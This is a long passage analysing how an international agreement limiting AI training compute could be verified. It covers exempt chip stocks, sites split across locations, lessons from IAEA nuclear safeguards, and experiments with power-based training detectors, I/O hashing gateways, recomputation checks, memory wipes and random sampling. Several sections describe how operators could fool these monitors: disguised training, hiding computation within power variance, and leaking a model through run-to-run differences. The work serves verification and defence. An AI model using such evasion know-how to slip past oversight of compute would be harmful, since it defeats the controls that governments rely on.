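Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on which training runs the agreement is meant to prevent. A cluster just below that size would need two to four years to repeat Grok 4's training, so inspectors, defectors and rival intelligence services would have a long time to notice it. The same cluster could complete a run that the MIRI draft forbids in a weekend. Even 750 H100-equivalents could do so in less than six weeks, in a building that would probably look like its neighbours in satellite images.

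### A grandfathered stock after three years

Suppose an agreement had exempted 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues project a total of about 200 million by the end of 2028, which would reduce the exempt share from about 1.5% to about 0.15%. They write of chips, but their starting figure is Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents. Their projection implies slower growth than Epoch AI measured over the past year, so the exempt share could fall faster than this.

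By contrast, better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the same result needs one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, in H100-equivalents | 20 million | 200 million |
| Exempt stock, if no chips fail | 300,000 | 300,000 |
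| Exempt share | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Time to match a model that took 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025 (16-bit) | 49 days | 1.8 days |

Chip failures would make only a modest difference. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, about 219,000 H100-equivalents would be left at the end of 2028, and the last figure would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 days.

A reader could conclude from the third row that the exemption has become ten times less important, or from the fourth that it has become 27 times more dangerous. Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on what the agreement is for, as it does with plans that track only new chips. The absolute amount is the better measure when the main fear is that a project will build a model that reaches a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a small group make a biological weapon.

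The share is the better measure when the main fear is that one side will gain a lead. In June 2025 the largest known data center had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By late 2026 the largest, Colossus 2, had about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. A secret cluster the size of the largest legal site in June 2025 would have had just over a quarter of the capacity of the largest one about 17 months later. More capable models trained at legal sites might also help defend against whatever the secret project produced.

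Old chips fall behind even faster at inference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives as one reason that Nvidia's newer GB300 has, by Epoch AI's model, eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. A grandfathered stock of chips might therefore still train a dangerous model but run far fewer copies of it than a legal competitor could.

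Smaller exemptions deserve the most attention under the absolute measure, because better methods make new kinds of training feasible at that scale. By the end of 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents could match a Grok 4-sized run of 2025 in 54 days instead of four years, and 750 H100-equivalents could do it in two years instead of 53. These figures assume that the secret project learns the new methods as soon as everyone else does. It probably would if companies published them, as Plan A requires, but perhaps not under the MIRI draft, which restricts such research.

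An agreement could try to keep the exempt stock's training ability constant by shrinking the stock each year. A stock of 300,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 100,000 after one year and to about 11,000 after three. By then the whole exemption would fit in a single building close to the smallest size that satellites can find, so negotiators would lose the ability to check it from outside that they had when they signed the agreement.

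### Combining many small sites

All these calculations treat a cluster as one site. To assemble 300,000 H100-equivalents from smaller sites, an owner would need 30 sites of 10,000, 400 sites of 750, or 18,750 sites of 16. Wasil and colleagues call this kind of dispersal an important weakness of monitoring from outside.

Splitting a training run across sites is technically harder than keeping it at one, because the sites must keep exchanging results. According to Epoch AI, developers have trained models across several campuses, but this is still uncommon and has not been done at the largest scale. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods that need less communication will make size limits harder to enforce. Better chips also make the limits harder to enforce, because the same computing power fits into a smaller building.

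Dispersal also gives inspectors more chances to find a site. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding each of 30 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. At 2 percent per site, the figure would be 45 percent. The chances would not be fully independent, because the sites would share suppliers, staff and designs. This could help either side, since one good disguise might protect every site and one invoice might lead inspectors to all of them.

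Lawyers can define a cluster so that separate sites count together. Distance is the easiest test to apply from outside. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center in its database if they have the same hardware owner or operator, even if no network connects them. But a distance test would not group the sites of a project spread across a country.

The US rule and the MIRI draft use connections as a criterion instead, but a numerical limit on connection speed becomes less useful as training methods need less communication. The MIRI draft's shared-task test covers slow connections and long distances, but inspectors must know what the chips are computing to apply it.

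Adding up all the chips that one owner controls avoids both problems, and company records can often show who the owner is. But a government could get around the rule by dividing its chips among several agencies or friendly companies, so a treaty between states would need a national total as well. The parties could also count sites as one cluster if the sites meet any one of the tests.

The choice among these definitions would affect what inspectors could do after finding an unreported site, though none would help them find it. Suppose the limit for inspection were 10,000 H100-equivalents and an inspector found a site with 9,900 that was one of 30 linked sites. If the agreement counted each site separately, the site would be lawful and the inspector would have no grounds to ask about others. If it counted linked sites together, the inspector could demand the network and purchase records that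 might lead to the other 29.

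## What inspectors can measure in a reactor, a stockpile and a data center

At each of those linked sites, an inspector would still have to establish what is there and what the owner has done with it. In nuclear inspection, the same evidence often establishes both, because any uranium that enters a plant must stay there, leave, or turn into something that a laboratory can identify. Chips also persist, but their computations do not, so an inspector could find every chip in a building and learn nothing about what they computed last month.

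### Fuel in a reactor

A large power reactor runs on fuel assemblies, bundles of uranium-filled rods that typically weigh more than half a tonne and carry serial numbers. Inspectors check them with a material balance, which the IAEA calculates for each accounting area of a site:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a reactor begins the year with 600 fuel assemblies in its core and cooling pool, receives 60 new ones and ships none, it should end with 660. If inspectors count 658, two are unaccounted for. For items that can be counted, the IAEA expects no discrepancy and investigates any it finds.

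*Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks* (2017) explains that about 1 percent of the uranium has typically turned into plutonium by the time fuel leaves a power reactor. A fuel assembly that started with 460 kilograms of uranium then contains about 4.6 kilograms of plutonium, so two assemblies contain more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

Inspectors usually don't have to count the fuel in a reactor's core. They can seal the closed reactor after refuelling, and if the seal is unbroken at the next visit, the earlier count still stands. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 such seals on material and equipment. Cameras can record fuel going in and out, and radiation detectors at the exits can detect a spent fuel assembly leaving the building.

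The fuel also preserves a record of how the reactor ran. It contains caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, and caesium-134, with a half-life of about two years. The longer fuel stays in a running reactor, the more caesium-134 it has relative to caesium-137. That ratio falls by about 27 percent in the first year after the fuel comes out. Both isotopes emit gamma rays, so inspectors can measure the ratio and compare it with the operator's records of heat output.

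*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) compares antineutrino detection with two other methods of roughly similar accuracy. A running reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through any shielding, so a detector can stand outside the building, though it must be there while the reactor is running. In reactors that use graphite to slow their neutrons, the neutrons gradually change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite. A graphite sample therefore shows about how much plutonium the reactor has made in its whole life, but inspectors have to drill sizable holes to take it. Measuring spent fuel is less intrusive, but inspectors need other information to interpret the result, and they must reach the fuel before it disappears, as it did in North Korea.

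Some evidence of how a reactor was operated survives even if the operator dissolves the fuel to extract its plutonium. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) examines how inspectors could reconstruct that history from the radioactive waste left behind.

### Plutonium and uranium in storage

A material balance is less conclusive for powders and liquids. Inspectors can count the cans in a store, tip them to check their weight and send samples to a laboratory, but every measurement has some error, so the balance is almost never exactly zero. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, 1 percent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant (which separates it from spent fuel) and 25 percent in a separate store for nuclear waste.

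If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an expected measurement error of 1 percent is about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An operator could remove a little at a time and let the loss pass as measurement error. Monthly balances would each cover about 670 kilograms, with an error of about 7 kilograms, but a badly calibrated instrument could be wrong in the same direction every month. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as accounts.

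The significant quantities allow for material lost in manufacturing. How often inspectors check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The table gives the standard detection goals from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. The IAEA can relax these goals once it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
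|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials, as pure compounds | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

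A state that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the weapon parts weeks before the next monthly check. Baker also reports criticism that the detection goals are outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than older ones. Inspectors do not measure every can. For the most sensitive materials, they aim for a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site, while the IAEA's lower standard is 20 percent.

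Swipe samples also work at enrichment plants, because centrifuges scatter tiny particles of uranium. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 5 percent, a particle enriched to 90 percent is strong evidence against the declaration. Like the plutonium specks at Yongbyon, though, the particle does not show how much material was produced.

Past production is harder to reconstruct for enriched uranium than for plutonium. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an uncertainty of plus or minus 120 tonnes in estimates of past production, enough for about 5,000 weapons. It proposes measuring radiation damage in the PTFE plastic gaskets of enrichment equipment. In its experiments, a dose similar to that from enriching uranium for one weapon caused measurable damage. As of 2021, no forensic method for enriched uranium had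 been established.

### What carries over to chips

For accounting purposes, chips are more like fuel assemblies than plutonium powder because they are separate objects with serial numbers. The difference between the recorded inventory and the physical count should therefore be zero. A data center that starts the year with 10,000 H100s, receives 500 replacements and sends away 480 failed chips should end with 10,020. If inspectors find only 10,000, then 20 are missing, and the owner cannot blame measurement error.

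The IAEA's list of ways to hide the diversion of nuclear material includes making dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. A data center operator could similarly install dummy servers or borrow real ones from another site. Inspectors could respond by testing a sample of the machines and visiting several sites on the same day.

Seals and cameras would show whether anyone had moved the hardware, as they do for nuclear material. They would work best on chips in storage, because technicians often open working servers to replace failed parts. Inspectors would then have to replace the seals or watch the repairs.

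Inspectors can also check the declared number of chips against a data center's power and cooling equipment. Krawec's proposed inventory would list cooling systems, networking equipment, memory and ordinary processors along with the AI chips. If a hall has enough power and cooling for 10,000 H100s but its owner has declared only 5,000, inspectors should ask what the extra capacity is for. The IAEA keeps a comparable list of the equipment that each nuclear plant needs to operate.

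Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in several ways. A state with a uranium mine can produce new material that no inspector has recorded, but chips have no natural source, and only a few companies can make advanced ones. Chips also fail as they age. If a tenth failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years, whereas plutonium-239 loses 0.03 percent of its mass to decay in that time. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a half-litre bottle and needs no electricity, while 10,000 H100s fill a building and draw as much power as a small town.

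But chips are not radioactive, so a radiation detector at a border cannot find them in a shipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that the number of manufacturers may not stay small. If China or others learn to make advanced chips in large numbers, governments could lose much of their control over supply before the verification technology is ready.

### What has no nuclear equivalent

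Inspectors can notice when a power reactor is switched to making weapon-grade plutonium, because its operator has to remove fuel much earlier than usual, and most power reactors must shut down to do that. The operator of an AI cluster can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model just by loading different software, and can switch back before the next inspection.

The IAEA allows a month for detecting a loss of plutonium. In that time, an operator with 10,000 H100s could complete ten three-day training runs, each at the MIRI draft's ceiling. With 300,000 H100s, even daily visits would be too infrequent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend continuous remote monitoring for AI, with site visits as a backup. They found that institutional inspectorates such as the IAEA already use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

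The monitors would have to record more than electricity use, because climate simulations and financial models also draw high power for long periods, as AI training does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training.

A seal on a reactor core shows that no plutonium has been removed, but a seal on a server rack shows only that the chips are still there, because a trained model can be copied out through a network cable. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make an unauthorised transfer easier to notice, although several terabytes fit on one storage drive. Inspectors who recovered stolen plutonium could weigh it to check that they had all of it, but if they recovered a stolen model, they could not tell how many copies remained.

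AI also has no agreed significant quantity. The MIRI draft prohibits new models above 10^24 FLOP, while the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU figure to 10^26. Compute thresholds have to change over time, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a given bomb design stays the same. A regulator that wants to cover only the largest models has to raise its threshold as models grow, while a treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching a particular level of ability has to lower its threshold as training methods improve.

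A compute threshold would not settle every case, because a model's danger also depends on its data and training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the change for inspectors as a move from checking whether a substance is present to judging whether a capability is dangerous. Few inspectors have been trained to make that judgment, and people who could make it would be expensive to hire. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who build leading AI models earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

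### A year without inspection

The difference is clearest if inspectors lose access for a year to both a large power reactor and a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

The reactor generates about 3,000 megawatts of heat. It uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and that fuel will contain about 200 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities. If inspectors return to find the core seal unbroken and every spent assembly in the cooling pool, they can conclude that the plutonium is still there. If ten spent assemblies are missing, they can estimate from the operating records and the remaining fuel that about 46 kilograms of plutonium went with them. They would not know where it was or whether the state had already made it into bomb parts.

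Inspectors could count the cluster's chips and check their serial numbers within days. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 1.25×10^26 FLOP during the year, enough for 125 training runs at the MIRI draft's ceiling. Electricity records would show how heavily the chips were used, but one forbidden run would account for only 0.8 percent of the year's consumption, well within the normal variation caused by differences in how efficiently software uses the chips.

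| What inspectors want to know | Reactor | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything still there? | Seals and a count of fuel assemblies | Seals and a count of chips |
| How much did it run? | Heat records and isotopes in the fuel | Electricity records |
| What did it produce? | An estimate of the plutonium in the fuel | Only what surviving logs, models and witnesses reveal |
| How could the product leave? | In heavy, highly radioactive assemblies | As a copy on a drive or over a network |

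The operator controls most of the cluster evidence in the third row and could have deleted it. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but these are debugging tools that operators can access through the chip's built-in software. Some storage drives keep a running total of the amount of data written to them, which would show heavy use but not what the data was. An honest operator with poor records would also struggle to prove that it had done nothing forbidden.

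Inspectors who take a late baseline can therefore establish the number of chips much more easily than their past use. If an exemption only delays the count, inspectors can reconstruct most of it later, provided the chips are still there or the sales records survive. If it suspends monitoring of what the chips compute, the evidence from the exempt period may be lost permanently. Governments are likely to resist workload checks more than chip counts, so a compromise could easily drop the checks whose evidence cannot be recovered later.

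One remedy would let an exempt site refuse visits but require it to keep recording. The operator would store its workload logs under seal, and inspectors would open them only when the exemption ended. Iran's case shows how this can fail. In February 2021 Iran let IAEA cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. The sanctions stayed, the IAEA did not get the recordings, and in 2022 Iran ordered many of the cameras removed. An AI agreement could require a second, encrypted copy of the logs, stored in a neutral country, that neither side could open alone. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the logs were accurate.

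Another remedy would be to exempt chips from workload checks only while they are switched off, as the MIRI draft requires for chips whose use inspectors cannot check. Electricity records would be much more useful under that rule, because a three-day training run that is hard to see in a year of heavy power use would stand out in a year of almost none.

### How long nuclear verification took

Nuclear inspectors did not have all these tools at first. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, 40 years before its board approved the Additional Protocol. Short-notice inspections are now routine, but according to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would at first have considered them "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

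Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. Developers would have to find ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete system that is easy to strengthen. In the 1990s reforms, the IAEA could adopt new techniques by majority vote, but wider inspection rights needed ratification in each country, which took years longer and still has not happened everywhere. To avoid such delays, an AI agreement could let its inspectorate update technical methods without a new treaty.

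*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) concludes that rules on data center computation could probably be verified after five years of serious effort, but not immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the full set of tools for a multilateral treaty would take at least six to eight years. Either timeline would be fast by nuclear standards but slow compared with the pace of change in AI. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given result would fall by a factor of more than 200 in five years.

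### Inspecting without revealing secrets

Nuclear plants contain secrets too, and inspectors have found ways to work without exposing them. Under the Additional Protocol, a government can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see to protect sensitive nuclear designs, commercial secrets or the security of a site. The host might cover equipment or put away documents, but the limits must not prevent the IAEA from establishing that no undeclared nuclear work is taking place.

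Brazil negotiated a similar compromise in 2004, although it had no Additional Protocol. It had put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect their design. After months of talks, the IAEA agreed to leave the machines covered, and Brazil let inspectors examine the pipes and valves connecting them. The ordinary safeguards rules also allow a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out.

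US and Russian inspectors have handled military secrets in comparable ways. Under the New START treaty, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. At Votkinsk, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left through the gate, but did not go inside. Baker also cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970.

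These methods could work well for counting chips, since a military data center could cover its screens and cables and leave only the serial numbers visible. Checking what the chips compute is harder, because the code and data that inspectors need as evidence are often secret themselves. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can measure how much uranium goes through a centrifuge and how enriched it becomes without learning how the centrifuge works. Measuring what enters and leaves a data center also helps less, because the same amount of electricity can support many different computations.

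The MIRI draft would use more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Harack and colleagues would place special verification hardware in data centers and send confidential records to a neutral data center that both sides had checked. Computers there would examine the records and report only whether the operator had followed the rules. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a spying device in the equipment or altered the results.

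Arms inspectors have handled a simpler form of this problem by letting the host examine their instruments, then testing the instruments on known samples to detect sabotage. A computer that checks secret workloads has many more places to hide a fault or spying device than a tape measure or radiation detector does. Until both sides trust such a computer, managed access could confirm how many chips a military site has and whether they are switched off, but not whether the running chips are doing permitted work.

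## Tests of methods for checking what chips compute

If the owner of a running data center labels it "inference only" or "not AI", inspectors need evidence of what its chips are computing. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the power chips draw and in the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Most experiments used a single chip or a few servers, and some of the most ambitious designs have only been simulated.

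### Recognising training from power and other readings

During training, chips repeatedly run examples through the model, work out how its weights should change, and update them. Inference involves only the first step, so the two leave different patterns in a chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used power, network and chip-use data to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody was trying to disguise the chips' activity in those tests.

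Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also tested a classifier against disguised workloads. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine chip models from a laptop processor to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Its accuracy averaged about 92 percent on kinds of disguise that were new to it, but was only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases.

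The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that was not training. At a site with 10,000 chips running only inference, that rate would flag about 300 chips at any moment. Inspectors would have to look for groups of chips that stay flagged for days, as chips in a large training run would.

The readings also pass through software that the operator controls. A cloud company can use the readings to check a tenant, because the tenant cannot alter them. An inspector checking the cloud company would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, and today's chips do not do this.

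An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It also detected most disguised training, though one disguise worked fairly well until they added a rule to detect it. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a successful one would use more chip time.

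A more basic objection to the label "inference only" is that inference can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Most of that computation is inference. An operator could generate the answers at an "inference-only" site and update the model somewhere else, and even a perfect classifier would detect only inference at the first site. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, Cankaya expects that a site's ratio of training to inference would reveal too little to stop covert development. He wants evidence that identifies every run of a model.

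### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Inspectors can also look for anything the operator has not declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to recordings of the current drawn by an H200 while it was idle or doing inference. The detector had no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training.

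Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which short bursts of training were hidden among inference. It detected all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Almost all of those hours were idle time, and less than half an hour was declared inference, too little to establish how often honest inference would trigger an alarm. Even at that rate per chip, a site that monitored 10,000 chips separately would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

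The method depends on accurate reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the detector may raise constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can later miss training without any sign of a fault. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data completely hid one of the disguised runs. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, spread it over several days and later test the detector by running training of their own.

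An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The detector correctly raised an alarm almost continuously during non-AI work that was not on its list. It is therefore useful for checking a "not AI" label if the owner runs a short list of stable programs. A cloud company with thousands of customers could not easily supply such a list. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip and did not test disguises that adapted to his detector.

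### Metering a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment, so two other papers examine what a power meter can reveal. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm that needs at least two meter readings a second. The detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

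They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only an extreme form of one worked. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise nearly doubled or more than tripled the computation needed for the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation, not a real data center, and the detector also responds to other work with a similar rhythm.

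Measuring the amount of hidden computation is much harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation of an A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020. With 16-bit numbers, it varied by a factor of two, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. An operator could therefore run the declared work at low energy per operation and use the energy saved for hidden computation.

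From these measurements, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that could be consistent with a power record. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work in a simpler format runs faster. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

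The limit on the hidden share fell sharply, to 0.059, when the inspectors could rerun the declared work and observe the conditions under which the chip had run it. But if the same fraction applied to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Power meters are therefore better at detecting the pattern of training than at proving that no other work took place.

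### Recording traffic and running samples again

Watching a data center's internet connection from outside reveals little about training. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Inspectors could learn more by recording what goes in and out, then checking whether the declared work accounts for it.

The most detailed design is from June 2026. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put a gateway device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The procedure has five steps:

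1. Guards and inspectors make sure that the cluster has no other connection.
2. The gateway cleans each packet of data. It overwrites fields that could carry a hidden message and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry one either.
3. The gateway computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
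4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data, along with the model that produced it, into a sealed computing facility.
5. Computers there run the work again and check that the results match the hashes. The inspectors learn whether the work passed, but do not see the data.

The operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors want, because the inspectors already have the hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. Both sides supply the random numbers used to clean packets, so neither can use those numbers to send a message.

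Nobody has reported building the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers could send out 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Existing network equipment cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. By their deliberately high estimate, the operator would need about €22.5 million of hard drives to store a year of records, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

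The design assumes that the cluster mainly runs language models for outside customers. It tries to stop the results of hidden computation from leaving the cluster, but does not directly prevent the computation itself. An operator could still hide information in the small differences between repeat runs of a model. If the operator controlled every output at a fully used site with 200,000 chips, it could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making repeat runs exactly identical would prevent this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is becoming practical.

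To show that there was no hidden work, inspectors also have to account for the site's capacity. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip can produce 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so 10,000 chips could produce about 1.7 trillion a day. If the hashes cover only half that amount, half the capacity is unexplained. Some of the gap will be idle time and inefficiency, and power readings would help inspectors estimate how much.

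### How closely a second run matches

Running a model again on the same input often gives a slightly different answer. Computers round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and the order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. An inspector who required an exact match would often accuse honest operators.

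DiFR has both sides use the same seed, the starting value for the random choices a model makes as it writes. The inspector feeds the prompt and the recorded answer back through the model and measures how far each token is from the one the model should have chosen. With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Checking an answer also takes less chip time than generating it, because the chip can process a finished text all at once, often three to five times as fast.

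Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, running on A100 and H200 chips. When they substituted a compressed version of a model, DiFR detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand tokens. When results for the largest model came from a mixture of chip types, DiFR still detected the compressed version but could not reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a slightly different setting for randomness.

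Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They tested it against a simple attempt to fool the detector, but not against a government hiding a second workload. DiFR can show that a recorded answer came from the declared model, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need the traffic records and the capacity accounts.

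Recomputing training is less developed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol for inference and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The protocol divides the work into blocks that a client can check separately and in parallel. For each block, the client confirms that the hashes match and that the numbers agree within a small tolerance. The checks run inside protected areas of a chip, which the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. This may satisfy a company's customers, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust any commercial vendor's chips that far.

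Designating a site "inference only" can avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors need not recompute a training run if they can show that genuine inference uses nearly all of the site's capacity. They would still need to recompute training at sites that openly train models, to check that each run was the declared one.

The next step is to combine the parts on real equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written after late July 2026 by the British engineering firm Amodo, says the firm is creating a pilot with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s, but gives no results. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team is trying to defeat verification methods on H100 servers. The team publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make its results more useful than a demonstration by the developers.

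### Wiping a cluster's memory

An operator could also leave a hidden model or a half-finished training run in the cluster's memory and return to it between checks. Inspectors could prevent this by having the operator overwrite all of the memory and prove it. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on Amodo's blog, explains one method. The inspectors send a starting number, from which the cluster calculates enough data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations, with a time limit too short for the cluster to recalculate the data. If the answers are correct and on time, the inspectors' data must have filled almost all of the memory.

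Amodo demonstrated the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, wiping an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the machine's 2,000 megabytes of memory. The firm also measured the speed of the calculations on a server with H200 chips, and from this estimated that wiping one tray of GB200 chips would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. Disks are the bottleneck because they write slowly. The drive that Amodo tested was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 170 over a full terabyte.

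If a site wiped its memory once a month, a 43-minute wipe would take up 0.1 percent of its working time and a 24-hour wipe 3.3 percent. All the machines have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data from one to another. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches, which also have memory. It ran these tests on its own machines, with no operator trying to evade the wipe.

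A monthly wipe would not stop a hidden project that finished between wipes, such as a three-day training run on 10,000 H100s. But the operator would have to get the finished model out before the next wipe, so wiping is most useful when combined with a gateway that limits what can leave.

### How much random checks can prove

Inspectors cannot run everything again, but a fairly small random sample can rule out large amounts of cheating. Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded work breaks the agreement. The chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − f)^n. With 300 checks and 1 percent of the work in breach, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So if 300 checks find nothing, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the work is in breach. In general:

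**upper limit on the share in breach = 3 / n**

The limit does not depend on the size of the site. Three thousand clean checks give a limit of 0.1 percent whether the site has 1,000 chips or 100,000.

The rule holds only if the operator cannot predict which work the inspectors will choose and the checks recognise every breach they sample. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also requires that no check fails. If one does, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. A failure might be a hardware fault, and Cankaya warns that a cheating operator could pass off real violations as malfunctions. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check.

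A small percentage of a large chip stock's output can still be a lot of computation. A state with a million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 1.25×10^28 FLOP in a year, and one-thousandth of that is enough for 12 training runs at the MIRI draft's ceiling. To limit undetected violations to the equivalent of one such run a year, inspectors would need about 37,500 checks, all finding no violation, with work sampled in proportion to the computation it used. That is just over 100 checks a day, which is quite feasible for an automated system.

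The calculation changes if part of the capacity is exempt. Inspectors cannot sample an exempt site, so they have to allow for the possibility that all of its work is in breach. If e is the exempt fraction of total capacity, the limit becomes:

**upper limit on all capacity = e + (1 − e) × 3 / n**

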